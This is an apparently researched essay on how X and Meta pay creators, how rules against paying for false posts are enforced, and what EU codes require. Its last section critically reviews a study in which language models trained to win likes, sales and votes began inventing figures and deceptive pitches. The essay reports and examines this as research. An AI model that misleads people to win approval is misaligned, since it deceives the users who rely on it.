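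Even that might miss much of the effect, because pay can change who becomes a creator. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues describe research on online reviews in which payments attracted new reviewers while existing ones wrote less. They also recount that YouTube dropped nearly all its entry requirements for paid creators in 2012, and that an influx of bad actors led it to bring requirements back in 2017. The studies by Kerkhof and by Abou El-Komboz and colleagues covered people who were already making videos before the rules changed. Many were hobbyists who had started for reasons other than money and earned very little. Such samples wouldn't include someone who opens twenty pages because a payout programme exists, and that person probably has the least to lose by deceiving people.

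## What happened each time X rewrote its payment rules?

X has changed how it pays creators many times since July 2023, often because people had learned to exploit the existing rules. The table lists the main changes and what each was mainly about. In the table, "reach" includes views and other reactions.

| Date | Change | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Creators share revenue from advertisements among replies | Reach |
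| October 2023 | Posts that a Community Note corrects earn nothing | Accuracy |
| November 2024 | Engagement from paying users earns money | Reach |
| January 2026 | Only views in paying users' home feeds earn money | Reach |
| March 2026 | Creators who post unlabelled AI war videos lose payments | Accuracy |
| April 2026 | Bulk reposters and habitual clickbait accounts earn less | Originality, partly accuracy |
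| May 2026 | Views of copied posts count for the original creator | Originality |
| September 2026 | Home-feed views earn money only for original posts | Reach and originality |
| November 2026 | Invited creators earn a bonus for posting videos regularly | Output and originality |

None of X's published formulas pays more for an accurate post than for an equally popular false one. Accuracy affects pay only through penalties, which apply when someone catches the falsehood.

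### Advertisements among the replies

Under the first programme, X paid creators a share of the revenue from advertisements in the replies to their posts. According to X's *Ads Revenue Sharing*, only views by verified users counted. By then, anyone could become verified by subscribing to X Premium, the paid version of the site, and creators had to subscribe too. They also needed 15 million impressions (appearances of a post on someone's screen) in three months. X later lowered the threshold to 5 million, as Search Engine Land reported.

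A long argument under a post left room for more advertisements, so creators could earn more by starting arguments. Subscribing also helped them reach people. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that the 2023 ranking code multiplied subscribers' scores by 4 for users who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Subscribers got a blue checkmark, which had once meant that Twitter had confirmed an account was authentic. The European Commission called the paid checkmark deceptive in preliminary findings in July 2024.

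Complaints began with the first payments. BGR's *Twitter Finally Started Paying Creators* reported that one writer had received nearly $25,000 and warned that the money might make the site worse. On the same day, Kaplan and Gogarty's *Right-wing misinformers and bad actors have already earned tens of thousands* (2023), written for the liberal watchdog Media Matters, counted over $80,000 in payments to nine people known for spreading misinformation or extremism. Kaplan and Gogarty chose the nine by reputation, so the total doesn't show how much money came from false posts.

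Other creators found the pay too low. Tubefilter's *Advertisers don’t want to give X money* (2024) mentions one who worked out that she was getting $8.52 per million impressions. At that rate, she would need about 117 million impressions to earn $1,000.

X first changed its payment rules to address accuracy on 29 October 2023. X's owner, Elon Musk, announced that posts would earn nothing if Community Notes corrected them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says X (Twitter) Will Disable Ad Revenue Sharing* (2023). Community Notes are short corrections that volunteers write and rate. The rule targets falsehood directly, but it affects only posts that volunteers notice and agree to correct. For all other posts, the incentive to start arguments stayed the same.

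### Engagement from paying users

On 9 October 2024, X announced that it would stop paying creators for advertisements in replies and instead pay them for engagement from Premium users. The change took effect on 8 November. X said that up to 25% of subscription payments would go to creators, but The Washington Times (2024) noted that X did not explain how it would calculate each creator's share. Engagement from users on more expensive plans counted for more.

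The new formula made creators' income less dependent on advertisers, many of whom had left. Social Media Today estimated that 2 million subscribers paying $8 a month would provide about $4 million a month for creators, compared with the roughly $5 million X had reportedly been paying. Under the new formula, a post that no advertiser wanted to appear beside could also, in principle, earn as much as any other.

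Social Media Today compared the scheme to a pyramid, because creators could raise their income by persuading followers to subscribe, and those followers could then try to do the same. It didn't expect creators' behaviour to change much, since the old formula had already pushed them to provoke replies. Tubefilter predicted that subscribers would flood one another's posts with pointless replies to make money.

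X said it would count only genuine interactions, but something like Tubefilter's prediction seems to have come true. In January 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said that about half of reply spam came from people gaming the programme in groups on Telegram, a messaging app. PPC Land (2026) reported this but noted that he said little about how X detected it. This gaming also deceives readers who take staged replies for real interest, even if nothing in the posts is false.

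### From replies to the home feed

X's next fix, on 16 January 2026, was to stop paying for replies. According to X's *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026), payments would depend on how often Premium users saw a post in their home feeds. Bier promised that "creators will only be rewarded for bangers that make it to Timeline". X also more than doubled the amount it shared with creators and said it might give extra weight to formats such as long articles.

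We can estimate the effect with the two posts about the town's water. Suppose the accurate post again gets 100,000 views and the misleading one gets 360,000, all from subscribers. At the reply rates in that example, they get 1,000 and 18,000 replies. The misleading post would earn 18 times as much as the accurate one if X paid only for replies, and 3.6 times as much if it paid only for views. Paying for views is therefore an improvement, but the misleading post keeps its ranking advantage because X still ranks posts partly by predicted replies.

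X also offered users in the United States a $1 million prize for the best article of the next payment period. Entries had to be original and at least 1,000 words long. X said it would judge them mainly by home-feed impressions from subscribers. One user suggested giving $10,000 each to the top 100 articles instead. A single prize makes a small lead in views extremely valuable, as in the contest between creators that Immorlica and colleagues modelled. X barred fraudulent and manipulative entries but announced no reward for careful checking.

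### War videos and foreign accounts

In early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel launched airstrikes on Iran, AI-generated war footage spread widely on X. Many of the videos supposedly showed Iranian missiles hitting Israel, according to 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage*.

On 3 March X announced that creators who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they were AI-generated would lose payments for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) called the rule narrow, because it covers only videos of armed conflict and only creators in the payout programme. X planned to find violations through Community Notes or through hidden data that AI tools leave in files. The rule concerns accuracy, but it wouldn't cover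 genuine footage from an old war with a new caption.

Later that month, Bier announced that X would give more weight to impressions from a creator's home region. He wanted to discourage accounts abroad from posting about American politics to attract American viewers. Users in small countries objected that they would earn very little, and Bier suggested that they write about their daily lives. Musk paused the plan before it took effect, according to Engadget's *X is changing its revenue-sharing policy* (2026).

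Indicator's *X planned to rein in overseas info hustlers then Elon stepped in* presented X's plan as a way to reduce slop and deception. A similar rule on Facebook might have cut the income of meme factories posing as One Nation supporters. But location is a crude proxy for deception. X's rule would also have cut the pay of an honest Portuguese reporter covering Washington, but not that of an American inventing stories about American politics.

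### Copied posts and clickbait

On 11 April, Bier turned to aggregators, accounts that republish other people's posts and news in bulk. He wrote that flooding the site with a hundred stolen reposts and clickbait every day had crowded out real creators. In posts reported by Impress Watch (2026), he said X had cut all aggregators' payouts to 60% for the current payment cycle and would deduct another 20% in the next. X was also testing ways to identify who originally wrote a post and give that person part of the money. Creators who habitually put "BREAKING" on their posts would face a permanent deduction.

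X left these posts in circulation. According to Social Media Today, Bier said the company would not restrict speech or reach but would not pay for manipulation.

How much the cuts help users depends on which pay X reduces. In the earlier model, a creator with r = 1 and k = 0.5 produced one unit of quality and two of deception, and user value was −1. If X cuts the whole account's pay to 60%, both kinds of effort fall by 40% and user value rises only to −0.6. If X could cut the pay for deception alone, quality would stay at 1 and user value would rise to −0.2. Another drawback of a permanent deduction is that a creator who gives up clickbait wouldn't get the lost income back.

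TechBriefly's *X reduces payments to clickbait aggregators by 60%* (2026), whose headline gets the size of the cut wrong, described complaints from conservative account holders who had lost their payments. One of them, Dominick McGee, had 1.6 million followers and had been earning $55,000 a year. He said he got no warning.

TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026) objected that X was punishing behaviour its own programme had encouraged, and that X hadn't defined clickbait or explained how creators could appeal. Clickbait is hard to identify by a word like "BREAKING", because an accurate news alert may include it and the author of a false one can easily switch to "JUST IN".

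In May, X took further action against copying. Bier said it had found large accounts using software to reupload smaller accounts' content without credit. X began to identify these posts and assign all their impressions to the original creator, according to PetaPixel's *X is Cracking Down on Accounts* (2026). When this works, the original creator gets paid for the post and the copier earns nothing. This is fairer to photographers and film-makers, but it doesn't address accuracy. If the copied video is a hoax that nobody has flagged, the extra money goes to the person who made it up.

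### Paying for original content

X stopped admitting creators to the revenue-sharing programme on 7 August 2026 and closed it a month later. Ammon News' *X replaces ‘misaligned’ revenue sharing program with Original Content Rewards* (2026) reported that the company itself called the old scheme misaligned. Bier had left his post about a week before the announcement and become an adviser.

The replacement opened on 8 September and bases payments on what X's *Original Content Rewards Program* (2026) calls qualified impressions. A view qualifies if at least half of the post is visible in a Premium subscriber's home feed. X counts each account only once per post and excludes advertising, fake views and fraud. These conditions help to establish that a real subscriber could see the post, but not that it was true or worth reading. X doesn't say how much it pays per qualified impression.

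To apply, a creator needs 500 verified followers and 500,000 home-feed impressions from verified users in the past 90 days, not counting replies. X doesn't say whether these impressions must meet the stricter test for qualified impressions. The old programme required 5 million impressions over about the same period but counted views by non-subscribers. The new threshold is therefore easier to reach only for creators who got more than a tenth of their old impressions from subscribers' home feeds. X reviews each application, so reaching the threshold doesn't guarantee admission.

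The programme covers original work in any format and excludes copies, lightly edited versions and simple compilations. Commentary counts as original if it adds a real perspective. These rules make it harder to earn money by recycling other people's posts, including false ones. But they don't exclude a creator who invents a story about contaminated water, since nobody else has written it, and that story may be more original than an accurate post that only repeats the official test result.

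Under X's separate accuracy rules, posts earn nothing if they contain disinformation or misleading material, or if they have a Community Note that users have rated helpful. The rule on AI war videos carries over to the new programme. X doesn't explain how it will identify misleading posts that have no note. The Desk's *X.com to revamp revenue-sharing program for content creators* (2026) predicted confusion, because the programme welcomes memes and commentary while penalizing false statements that some people might regard as opinion. Its writer disclosed earning money from the old programme.

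An X product manager told Digiday that the aim was quality over quantity, but in its article *X creates a new revenue model for creators* (2026), people who work with creators and advertisers were mostly sceptical. The head of one influencer-marketing company said his creators hadn't talked about X in years. If well-known creators stay away, more of the money will go to people with less reputation to lose, whatever quality standards the rules set.

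### Since September

In November, X began inviting some creators to join a pilot called the Video Kickstart Bonus. They earn the bonus by posting 15 videos on 15 different days within about a month (Hutchinson, 2026, *X launches new bonus program for video creators*). The videos must be the creator's own, in vertical format and under three minutes long, though creators can reuse videos they have posted elsewhere.

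The published conditions don't require anyone to watch the videos, so a misleading title wouldn't increase the bonus. The bonus therefore gives creators less incentive to deceive than payment by views does. But it does encourage them to make videos quickly, and participants also get faster entry to the main programme, where views determine their income.

No controlled study has isolated the effect of any of these changes on what people post. Creators' complaints and X's statements about spam suggest that people noticed the rules and adapted to them, but they don't show whether deception rose or fell. A simple comparison of posts before and after a change wouldn't show what the change caused. In January 2026, for example, X changed the formula and doubled the money available at the same time, so the comparison couldn't separate the two effects.

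The Chinese social network Weibo tried a different payment scheme when it began paying users to correct misinformation. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) compared the first 90 days with an estimate of what would have happened without payments. More people took part than estimated and they wrote more corrections, whose quality was about the same as estimated. But each correction drew much less engagement than estimated, and the number of corrections Weibo displayed did not clearly increase.

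## Do rules against paying for false content remove the incentive?

Other platforms have rules similar to X's, under which a corrected post earns nothing, so platforms can reply that they already refuse to pay for falsehood. Meta's rules bar payment for posts that its outside fact-checkers have rated false, and an account that keeps sharing such posts can lose the right to earn anything. TikTok doesn't pay for content that breaks its community guidelines, and YouTube doesn't pay for videos that contradict the scientific consensus on climate change, according to *Digital platforms are funding disinformation*, an article by the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es.

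In the model of a creator who chooses between quality and deception, a rule against paying for false content raises *k*, the cost of deception. The size of the increase depends on how often someone notices a falsehood, whether the platform then acts, and how much the creator loses. Platforms publish very little about any of this, but outsiders have gathered enough evidence to show that enforcement is inconsistent.

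### Pages that kept getting paid

The most detailed test of Meta's rules comes from Bosnia and Herzegovina. What to Fix, the nonprofit that Rio runs, worked with Raskrinkavanje, a Bosnian organization that rates posts for Meta. They started with 290 Facebook pages that Raskrinkavanje had fact-checked at least ten times between 2020 and 2025. They compared the dates of the "false" ratings with the dates when each page appeared on Meta's lists of paid publishers. These ratings measure deception more directly than the anger or toxicity most studies measure.

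Desmarais reported for Euronews, in *Banned but still paid*, that 51 of the 290 pages (18%) had at some time belonged to a Facebook payout programme. A third of those had joined more than one. Meta also invited nine repeat offenders into its newer programme. One of them had 464 fact-checks against it, 424 of which remained uncorrected.

The 18% figure could mean that Meta's screening keeps most such pages out, but it could equally mean that few of the other 239 pages applied or had enough viewers to qualify.

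Once Meta had accepted a page into a payment programme, having content rated false seems to have had little effect on whether the page kept earning. *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (What to Fix, 2026) found no consistent link between how many of these ratings a page received during a contract and whether Meta restricted it. Some pages reached 30 before Meta paused their payments. Meta also seems to have suspended some pages from one programme while letting them earn from others, though it has since merged several of these programmes.

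Of the accounts that lost their payments, 84% got them back. More than half of the restrictions ended within a month, and some lasted only two days. What to Fix doesn't say how many accounts regained their payments, but it can't be more than 43, since only 51 had ever joined a programme.

A page can legitimately start earning again quickly if it corrects a post or successfully disputes a rating, because the fact-checker then lifts the rating. But several pages started earning again while Raskrinkavanje's ratings still stood.

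The study has other limits. It counts only one fact-checker's ratings, and Meta may have let some of them expire or relied on other partners. What to Fix had to reconstruct payment histories from its own saved copies of Meta's lists. Meta may also enforce its rules differently in larger markets. It didn't answer the researchers' questions.

*Truth, a casualty in Meta's content monetization program* (Docot, 2026) also identified at least five pages in the Philippines that had active payment status despite repeated flags for disinformation. Two had held that status since 2019. Docot was looking for such pages, so the count doesn't show how common they are.

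Meta can be slow to act even when someone reports specific accounts. Over about a year, What to Fix repeatedly reported 11 accounts to Meta that seemed to be linked to pro-Russian influence actors under EU sanctions. Four of them still showed signs of access to payments on 20 July 2026, according to its report *Meta Still Allows Accounts Affiliated with EU-Sanctioned FIMI Actors to Access Monetization* (2026). Meta replied that it is committed to complying with sanctions law. This case concerns who the accounts belonged to, not whether their posts were false, and signs of access don't prove that Meta paid them.

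### Reliable and unreliable sources

To test whether the rules have any effect, Science Feedback, a fact-checking nonprofit, compared low-credibility accounts with high-credibility ones. A list of bad pages isn't enough, because we don't know how many of them would earn money without the rules. Science Feedback left out accounts that seemed too small or inactive to qualify for payment. The table shows the percentage of the remaining accounts that seemed to be earning money in the report mentioned earlier and in two rounds of SIMODS, a European project.

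| Measurement | YouTube, low credibility | YouTube, high credibility | Facebook, low credibility | Facebook, high credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier report | 55.6% | 75.0% | 41.7% | 68.3% |
| SIMODS, spring 2025 | 76% | 79% | 20% | 60% |
| SIMODS, autumn 2025 | 81% | 90% | 22% | 51% |

Low-credibility accounts earn money less often than reliable ones in every row, which suggests that the rules filter some of them out. If both groups would otherwise have earned at the same rate, the figures in Science Feedback's earlier report imply that the rules stopped about 26% of the low-credibility accounts that would have earned money on YouTube and 39% of those on Facebook.

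The SIMODS results differ by platform. By the same calculation, Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 1* (2025) implies that YouTube stopped only 4% and Facebook 67%. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) implies 11% and 57% for the autumn. YouTube's autumn gap is based on about a hundred channels in each group and is barely larger than chance could produce. Facebook's gap is much clearer, though only 11 of its 51 eligible low-credibility accounts were earning.

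The calculation assumes that both groups are equally likely to seek payment, which may be wrong. A professional newsroom is more likely to have someone to fill in the forms, while a conspiracy theorist may care more about winning converts than earning income. In that case, enforcement doesn't explain the whole gap.

Researchers also had to infer who was earning. For YouTube, they checked each channel's ten latest videos and counted the channel as paid if at least three carried advertisements. An advertisement shows that YouTube sold space on the video, but not how much the channel received. For Facebook, they used Meta's lists of publishers whose videos can carry advertisements. These lists leave out publishers who earn only from photographs and text, so the true share of paid accounts could be higher.

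In the second SIMODS round, an account that fact-checkers found in the data counted as low-credibility if it had shared at least two false or misleading posts. If a platform refused to pay for those two posts but paid for the others, the account would still appear in the table as a failure. The figures therefore show that unreliable sources earn money, but not how much of it comes from their false posts.

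### Hoaxes that made money

Jestin Coler, an American, ran hoax news sites for nearly a decade. One of his stories, which spread in 2016, claimed that an FBI agent suspected of leaking Hillary Clinton's emails had died in an apparent murder-suicide. Coler told ProPublica, an investigative news organization, that he earned five figures a month from the sites, which he ran in his spare time. The money came from advertisements shown to Facebook users who clicked through to his sites, so a rule about Facebook's own payouts would not have affected it.

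This kind of business still exists, though Facebook has made links less visible. In Silverman's article for ProPublica, a man connected with the site SpaceXMania said it earned $500 to $1,500 a month from web ads. More than half of its visitors came from Facebook. One of its stories had Elon Musk publicly confronting Beyoncé and telling her to stop pretending to be country.

A payout programme gives hoaxers another source of income, but it is the one a platform can most easily cut off. Meta had stopped paying NO Filter Seeking Truth, a page that spread the false story about bounties for reporting undocumented people. Its manager told ProPublica that the page had lost the right to earn because it had collected so many penalties for false information. The page kept posting false stories. Some people will deceive without payment from the platform, out of conviction, for attention or for income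 from elsewhere.

### How long must a suspension last?

A little arithmetic shows why short suspensions do so little. Suppose honest work on a page earns *H* a month and deceptive work earns *D*. Each month, the platform catches the deceptive creator with probability *c* and stops payments for *s* months, after which the creator starts again. The creator earns for 1/c months on average, making D/c in that time, and the whole cycle lasts 1/c + s months. Average monthly income is therefore:

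(D/c) / (1/c + s) = D/(1 + cs)

Deception pays less than honesty when cs, the monthly chance of detection times the length of the suspension in months, is greater than D/H − 1, where D and H are the monthly incomes from deception and honesty. If D is twice H, cs must be greater than 1. With a one-month suspension and certain detection, the creator alternates between a month of double pay and a month of none, which averages out to the honest income. So the suspension can deter such a creator only if detection is certain and the creator would choose honesty when the two incomes are equal.

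The table gives average monthly incomes when honest work earns $1,000 and deceptive work earns $2,000.

| Suspension | 10% chance of detection | 50% chance | Certain detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | $1,987 | $1,935 | $1,875 |
| 1 month | $1,818 | $1,333 | $1,000 |
| 3 months | $1,538 | $800 | $500 |
| 12 months | $909 | $286 | $154 |

Most suspensions in the Bosnian study lasted less than a month. Suppose a page collected three false ratings a month and Meta suspended it only after thirty, the highest count What to Fix found. The page would earn for ten months before each suspension, so *c* would be about 0.1. A suspension would then have to last more than ten months to make honesty the better choice.

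The assumption that deception pays twice as much is invented, but it may be roughly right. In the second SIMODS round, posts from low-credibility accounts got about twice as many views per follower as posts from high-credibility accounts on TikTok, and about five times as many on YouTube and X. If income were proportional to views and D were five times H, suspensions would have to last more than four months to remove the incentive, even if detection were certain. But these ratios don't isolate the effect of falsehood. News organizations publish many routine stories, and they may post more often, which would raise their monthly income.

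Under this formula, creators keep their pay for the month in which the platform catches them. If the platform withholds that pay too, average income becomes D(1 − c)/(1 + cs). With D twice H, a one-month suspension then deters deception once the chance of detection exceeds one in three.

Cheap replacement accounts weaken all these penalties. Suppose the platform bans a page for life, but a new one costs *F* to set up and takes *m* months to start earning. The average income is now:

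(D − cF) / (1 + cm)

If replacing a banned page costs $100 and takes a month, deception still earns $1,300 a month at a 50% chance of detection, about as much as under a one-month suspension. A creator with a spare page ready skips the wait and earns $1,950 a month. The length of the ban doesn't matter, because the creator doesn't need the old page back.

A new page can find an audience quickly. PH News Now, a Filipino page created on 21 April 2026, posted six clips in early May that promised families nonexistent money for school expenses. Docot counted more than 1.5 million views. Entry requirements such as TikTok's 10,000-follower minimum help enforcement by making a lost account harder to replace, but they may not delay a successful hoaxer for long.

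Meta can stop paying someone when a connected account breaks its rules. This would address the problem if Meta could reliably identify the connections. ProPublica found networks on Facebook that created new pages after Meta removed some of their deceptive political advertisements. Those networks were buying advertisements rather than collecting payouts, but they show how easily an operator can continue after losing a page.

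Creators also have income that a payment ban doesn't affect. Platform payouts make up about a quarter of US creators' revenue, according to the projection Chen and colleagues cite. A deceptive creator with that mix of income would keep about $1,500 of the $2,000 after a permanent payment ban, still more than the $1,000 an honest creator would earn.

### What Meta lost with its fact-checkers

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop working with fact-checkers in the United States. It replaced them with a system like X's Community Notes (Lacourt, 2025, *Meta terminates its fact-checking programme*).

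The end of fact-checking in the United States removed the ratings that the payment rule depended on. According to What to Fix, Meta says that community notes carry no penalties. In the arithmetic, *c* falls to zero for American posts that break no other rule, and a longer suspension can't make up for that. The manager of NO Filter Seeking Truth, who lives in the southern United States, called the end of fact-checking "great information".

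Meta can still remove pages on other grounds. ProPublica identified 95 Facebook pages that regularly posted invented headlines, and after a review Meta removed 81 of them for using fake accounts or posing as Americans. Those rules don't apply to an American who posts falsehoods under her own name.

The old system did not catch everything either. Fact-checkers could examine only a small part of what people posted, and they rarely looked at misleading images that made no checkable claim.

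Platforms could also use notes written by users to help decide payments, as X does. Jeff Allen, a former Meta data scientist, told ProPublica that a notes system could in theory work as well as fact-checking or better, but that Meta was dropping fact-checking before the notes system was in place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, says there isn't enough evidence that notes can work as a safeguard on their own, according to EMARKETER. The more immediate problem for payments is that Meta imposes no financial penalty when a post receives a note, even an accurate one.

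Meta kept almost all its fact-checking commitments in the European Union but said it would continue to assess whether they should apply (Democracy Reporting International, 2025).

### What the European Union asks for

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society, including to public debate, and to take steps to reduce them. Maldita.es argues that this duty covers payout programmes that encourage disinformation. That reading is reasonable, but the duty is general and doesn't forbid platforms from paying for false posts that are otherwise lawful.

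The European Union's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), which companies sign voluntarily, sets out the specific promises. Under Measure 1.1, companies agree to keep advertisements away from disinformation and from sources that repeatedly break the companies' rules on it. Under Measure 1.2, they agree to tighten entry to revenue-sharing programmes and bar accounts that systematically post disinformation. They should also report how many accounts they have barred in each country. Auditors have been able to check these commitments since July 2025, according to the Transparency Centre, the code's official website.

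In January 2025, before the audits began, Meta withdrew from both measures. In the form it submitted, Meta (2025) says that Facebook and Instagram still enforce their payment policies but that it can't supply the required figures on how often they do so. It isn't clear whether this is still Meta's position, because the Transparency Centre (2025) lists Facebook as signed up to both measures in its September 2025 report.

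Google also replaced its list of commitments that January. Science Feedback says that both companies withdrew from key measures on payments to people who repeatedly spread misinformation, and that X has left the code. Google, YouTube and LinkedIn also dropped their fact-checking commitments, according to Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments*. The European association of fact-checkers, EFCSN, objected strongly in its *Statement on Platforms’ Reduced Commitments to the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), though its members had a financial interest because the code calls on platforms to pay fact-checkers fairly.

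A platform that declines a commitment must show that what it does instead works at least as well, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. Digital Journal reported that an EU official, asked about Meta withdrawing from the code, said "we cannot force them to stay". The official also said that signing the code doesn't create a presumption of innocence. So the outcome depends on whether regulators can tell how well a platform's measures work, which they can't do without data on payments.

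### What outsiders can see

Outsiders see very little of that data. Meta publishes lists of some accounts in its programmes, and What to Fix has downloaded them since October 2019, as its *Bankrolling Sanctioned Entities* explains. Without those copies, nobody outside Meta could have traced the Bosnian pages' payment histories. But the lists cover only video advertising programmes, which Meta has been replacing, and Instagram stopped publishing its lists in the second half of 2025.

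YouTube, TikTok and X don't publish lists of paid accounts, so researchers look for indirect signs of payment. Maldita.es found 20 YouTube channels, with over 21 million subscribers in total, that carried advertisements and had spread debunked climate claims. On X, it found more than 60 accounts with a Premium checkmark that had shared hoaxes about the 2024 floods in Valencia. A checkmark is much weaker evidence of payment than an advertisement, because many Premium subscribers don't qualify to be paid.

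On 12 January 2026, the SIMODS researchers used a new EU procedure to ask six platforms how much each account earned and whether particular posts had contributed to its income. The platforms must have this information, because they use it to calculate payments. None had replied by the time the researchers published their report in March.

Science Feedback wants the European Commission to make platforms tell approved researchers which accounts are earning money. Maldita.es also wants users to see when a platform is paying a creator, much as creators already have to disclose sponsorship. A label showing only whether an account is in a payout programme would reveal far less than publishing exact incomes, which would invade creators' privacy, and it would have made the Bosnian study much easier.

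### Honest creators who lose their income

Stricter rules would also punish some creators who did nothing wrong. If a platform wrongly suspends honest creators with monthly probability *w*, their average income is H/(1 + ws), so longer suspensions cost them money too.

A hypothetical platform has 1,000 paid accounts, 50 of them deceptive. While active, deceptive accounts earn $2,000 a month and honest ones earn $1,000. Each month the platform suspends 20% of the active deceptive accounts and mistakenly suspends 2% of the active honest ones, so in the first month it suspends 10 deceptive creators and 19 honest ones. If suspensions last a year, deceptive creators average $588 a month over time and honest ones $806. Honest creators then earn more than deceptive ones, but wrongful suspensions reduce their income by almost a fifth.

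Longer suspensions can't make up for a platform's failure to tell deceptive creators from honest ones. As suspensions lengthen, the ratio of deceptive to honest income approaches (D/H) × (w/c), where D and H are what deceptive and honest creators earn when not suspended, c is how often the platform catches deceptive creators, and w is how often it wrongly suspends honest ones. If D is twice H, honesty pays more only when c is more than twice w. A filter that flags words like "vaccine" or "war" might well fall short of that, since honest reporters use the same words.

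Nobody outside the platforms knows the real values of *w* and *c*. Some of the reinstatements in the Bosnian study may have corrected mistakes. What to Fix wants Meta to publish figures on restrictions, appeals and reinstatements. Creators, including Dominick McGee on X, have complained of losing their income without warning, but a few complaints aren't enough to establish an error rate.

The other objection is that these rules could discourage lawful speech. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called EU rules censorship when he announced the end of Meta's fact-checking in the United States, and a Meta spokesperson said the company wanted to avoid suppressing content by mistake. Refusing to pay for a post is milder than removing it, but people who live on this income may avoid subjects that could cost them a month's rent. Rasskazova's study of YouTube found that affected creators posted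 less. A government might also try to silence a critic by pressuring a platform to withhold payment, because the public would see no missing post.

The European Union's code excludes reporting errors, satire, parody and clearly identified partisan commentary from its definition of disinformation, and it requires companies to respect freedom of expression. These exceptions protect honest creators, but dishonest ones can also claim them. The largest Facebook page in the SpaceXMania network, with nearly 220,000 followers, labelled its content as satire.

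Good appeals make strict rules easier to defend. Under another part of the code, which Meta did keep, platforms agree to notify users they penalize for disinformation and to reverse mistakes without undue delay. In the example above, honest creators would average $980 a month instead of $806 if the platform corrected each wrongful suspension within a month while still suspending deceptive creators for a year. What to Fix proposes restoring payments automatically only to creators who successfully dispute a rating. Others would have to reapply and go through a human review, with suspensions rising from 30 days to 90, then a year, then life.

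## What changes when AI models write the content?

Human creators learn what a ranking system rewards by posting and seeing how their posts perform. Someone with a language model can train it on an audience's choices in an hour or two, then generate as many posts as they like. The training might teach the model to mislead people, and cheap production might make it worthwhile to publish posts that hardly anyone wants.

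### Training a model to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for likes, sales and votes. Each has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For the social media task, the models read a news article and wrote a post about it, with instructions to get the most likes while staying faithful to the facts. They also wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions and campaign speeches from candidates' biographies. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

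The model wrote two versions for each training item. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, each from a short biography, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each one read both versions, commented on them and chose one.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then measured each trained model's win rate against its untrained version on the test items, where 50% would be a tie.

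A stronger model, GPT-4o, checked the results for falsehood. It flagged sales pitches that seemed unfair or deceptive, and speeches and posts with figures that weren't in the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, but a trained model's post put the number at 80.

| Task | Model | Method | Gain in win rate (points) | Flagged before | Flagged after |
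|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 5.4 | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | Text feedback | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 2.8 | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Social media | Llama | Text feedback | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Sales | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales | Qwen | Text feedback | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
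| Sales | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama | Text feedback | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections | Qwen | Text feedback | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 4.2 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Llama | Text feedback | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |

The abstract gives only the most dramatic social media result, a 188.6% rise in disinformation. This result is for Qwen with text feedback, whose flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's posts also became more popular, but they contained fewer unsupported figures.

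The abstract's other comparisons mismatch results from different training methods or different models. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales from rejection fine-tuning with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing from text feedback, and that 14% is only about three extra pitches. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. El and Zou's 2026 abstract for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, repeats these pairs.

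### How much did deception help?

Unsupported figures can't explain most of Qwen's 7.5-point gain in win rate on social media. They appeared in only 4.79% of the trained model's posts. Even if those posts had won every vote instead of half, they would have added only 2.4 points, so at least 5 points came from posts without a flagged figure.

Some of those posts may have been false in other ways. The check would pass a post claiming that officials were hiding contaminated water if it contained no new numbers, and would fail a post for including a correct figure from the model's training data. Human reviewers agreed with the check on 18 of 20 social media posts, but an error rate of 10% would be larger than any of the rates in the table.

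El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Across both audiences, the social media check found more unsupported figures after training in three of eight comparisons and fewer in five. Sales misrepresentation rose in all eight, though often by only a few pitches.

The second experiment also shows how noisy these rates are. An untrained model's posts don't depend on which audience will judge them, so its rate should be about the same for both. But untrained Qwen's rate was 1.66% in one experiment and 2.70% in the other, and untrained Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%.

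In a test, 38 people chose between product descriptions that Llama had written before and after text-feedback training. They preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices (56%), close to the result in simulation. The training therefore seems to have made the sales text more appealing to people. It's much less clear that deception made it more appealing, because the test covered only 49 products, and at the rate in the table, only about one of the trained descriptions would have been misleading. El and Zou also treated the 925 choices as independent, although the same people made many of them, so the result is less certain than their statistics suggest.

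Nobody ran a similar test with social media posts. The simulated readers couldn't look at the original article or unfollow an account that had misled them. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to punish an invented claim.

### Inventing evidence for a jury

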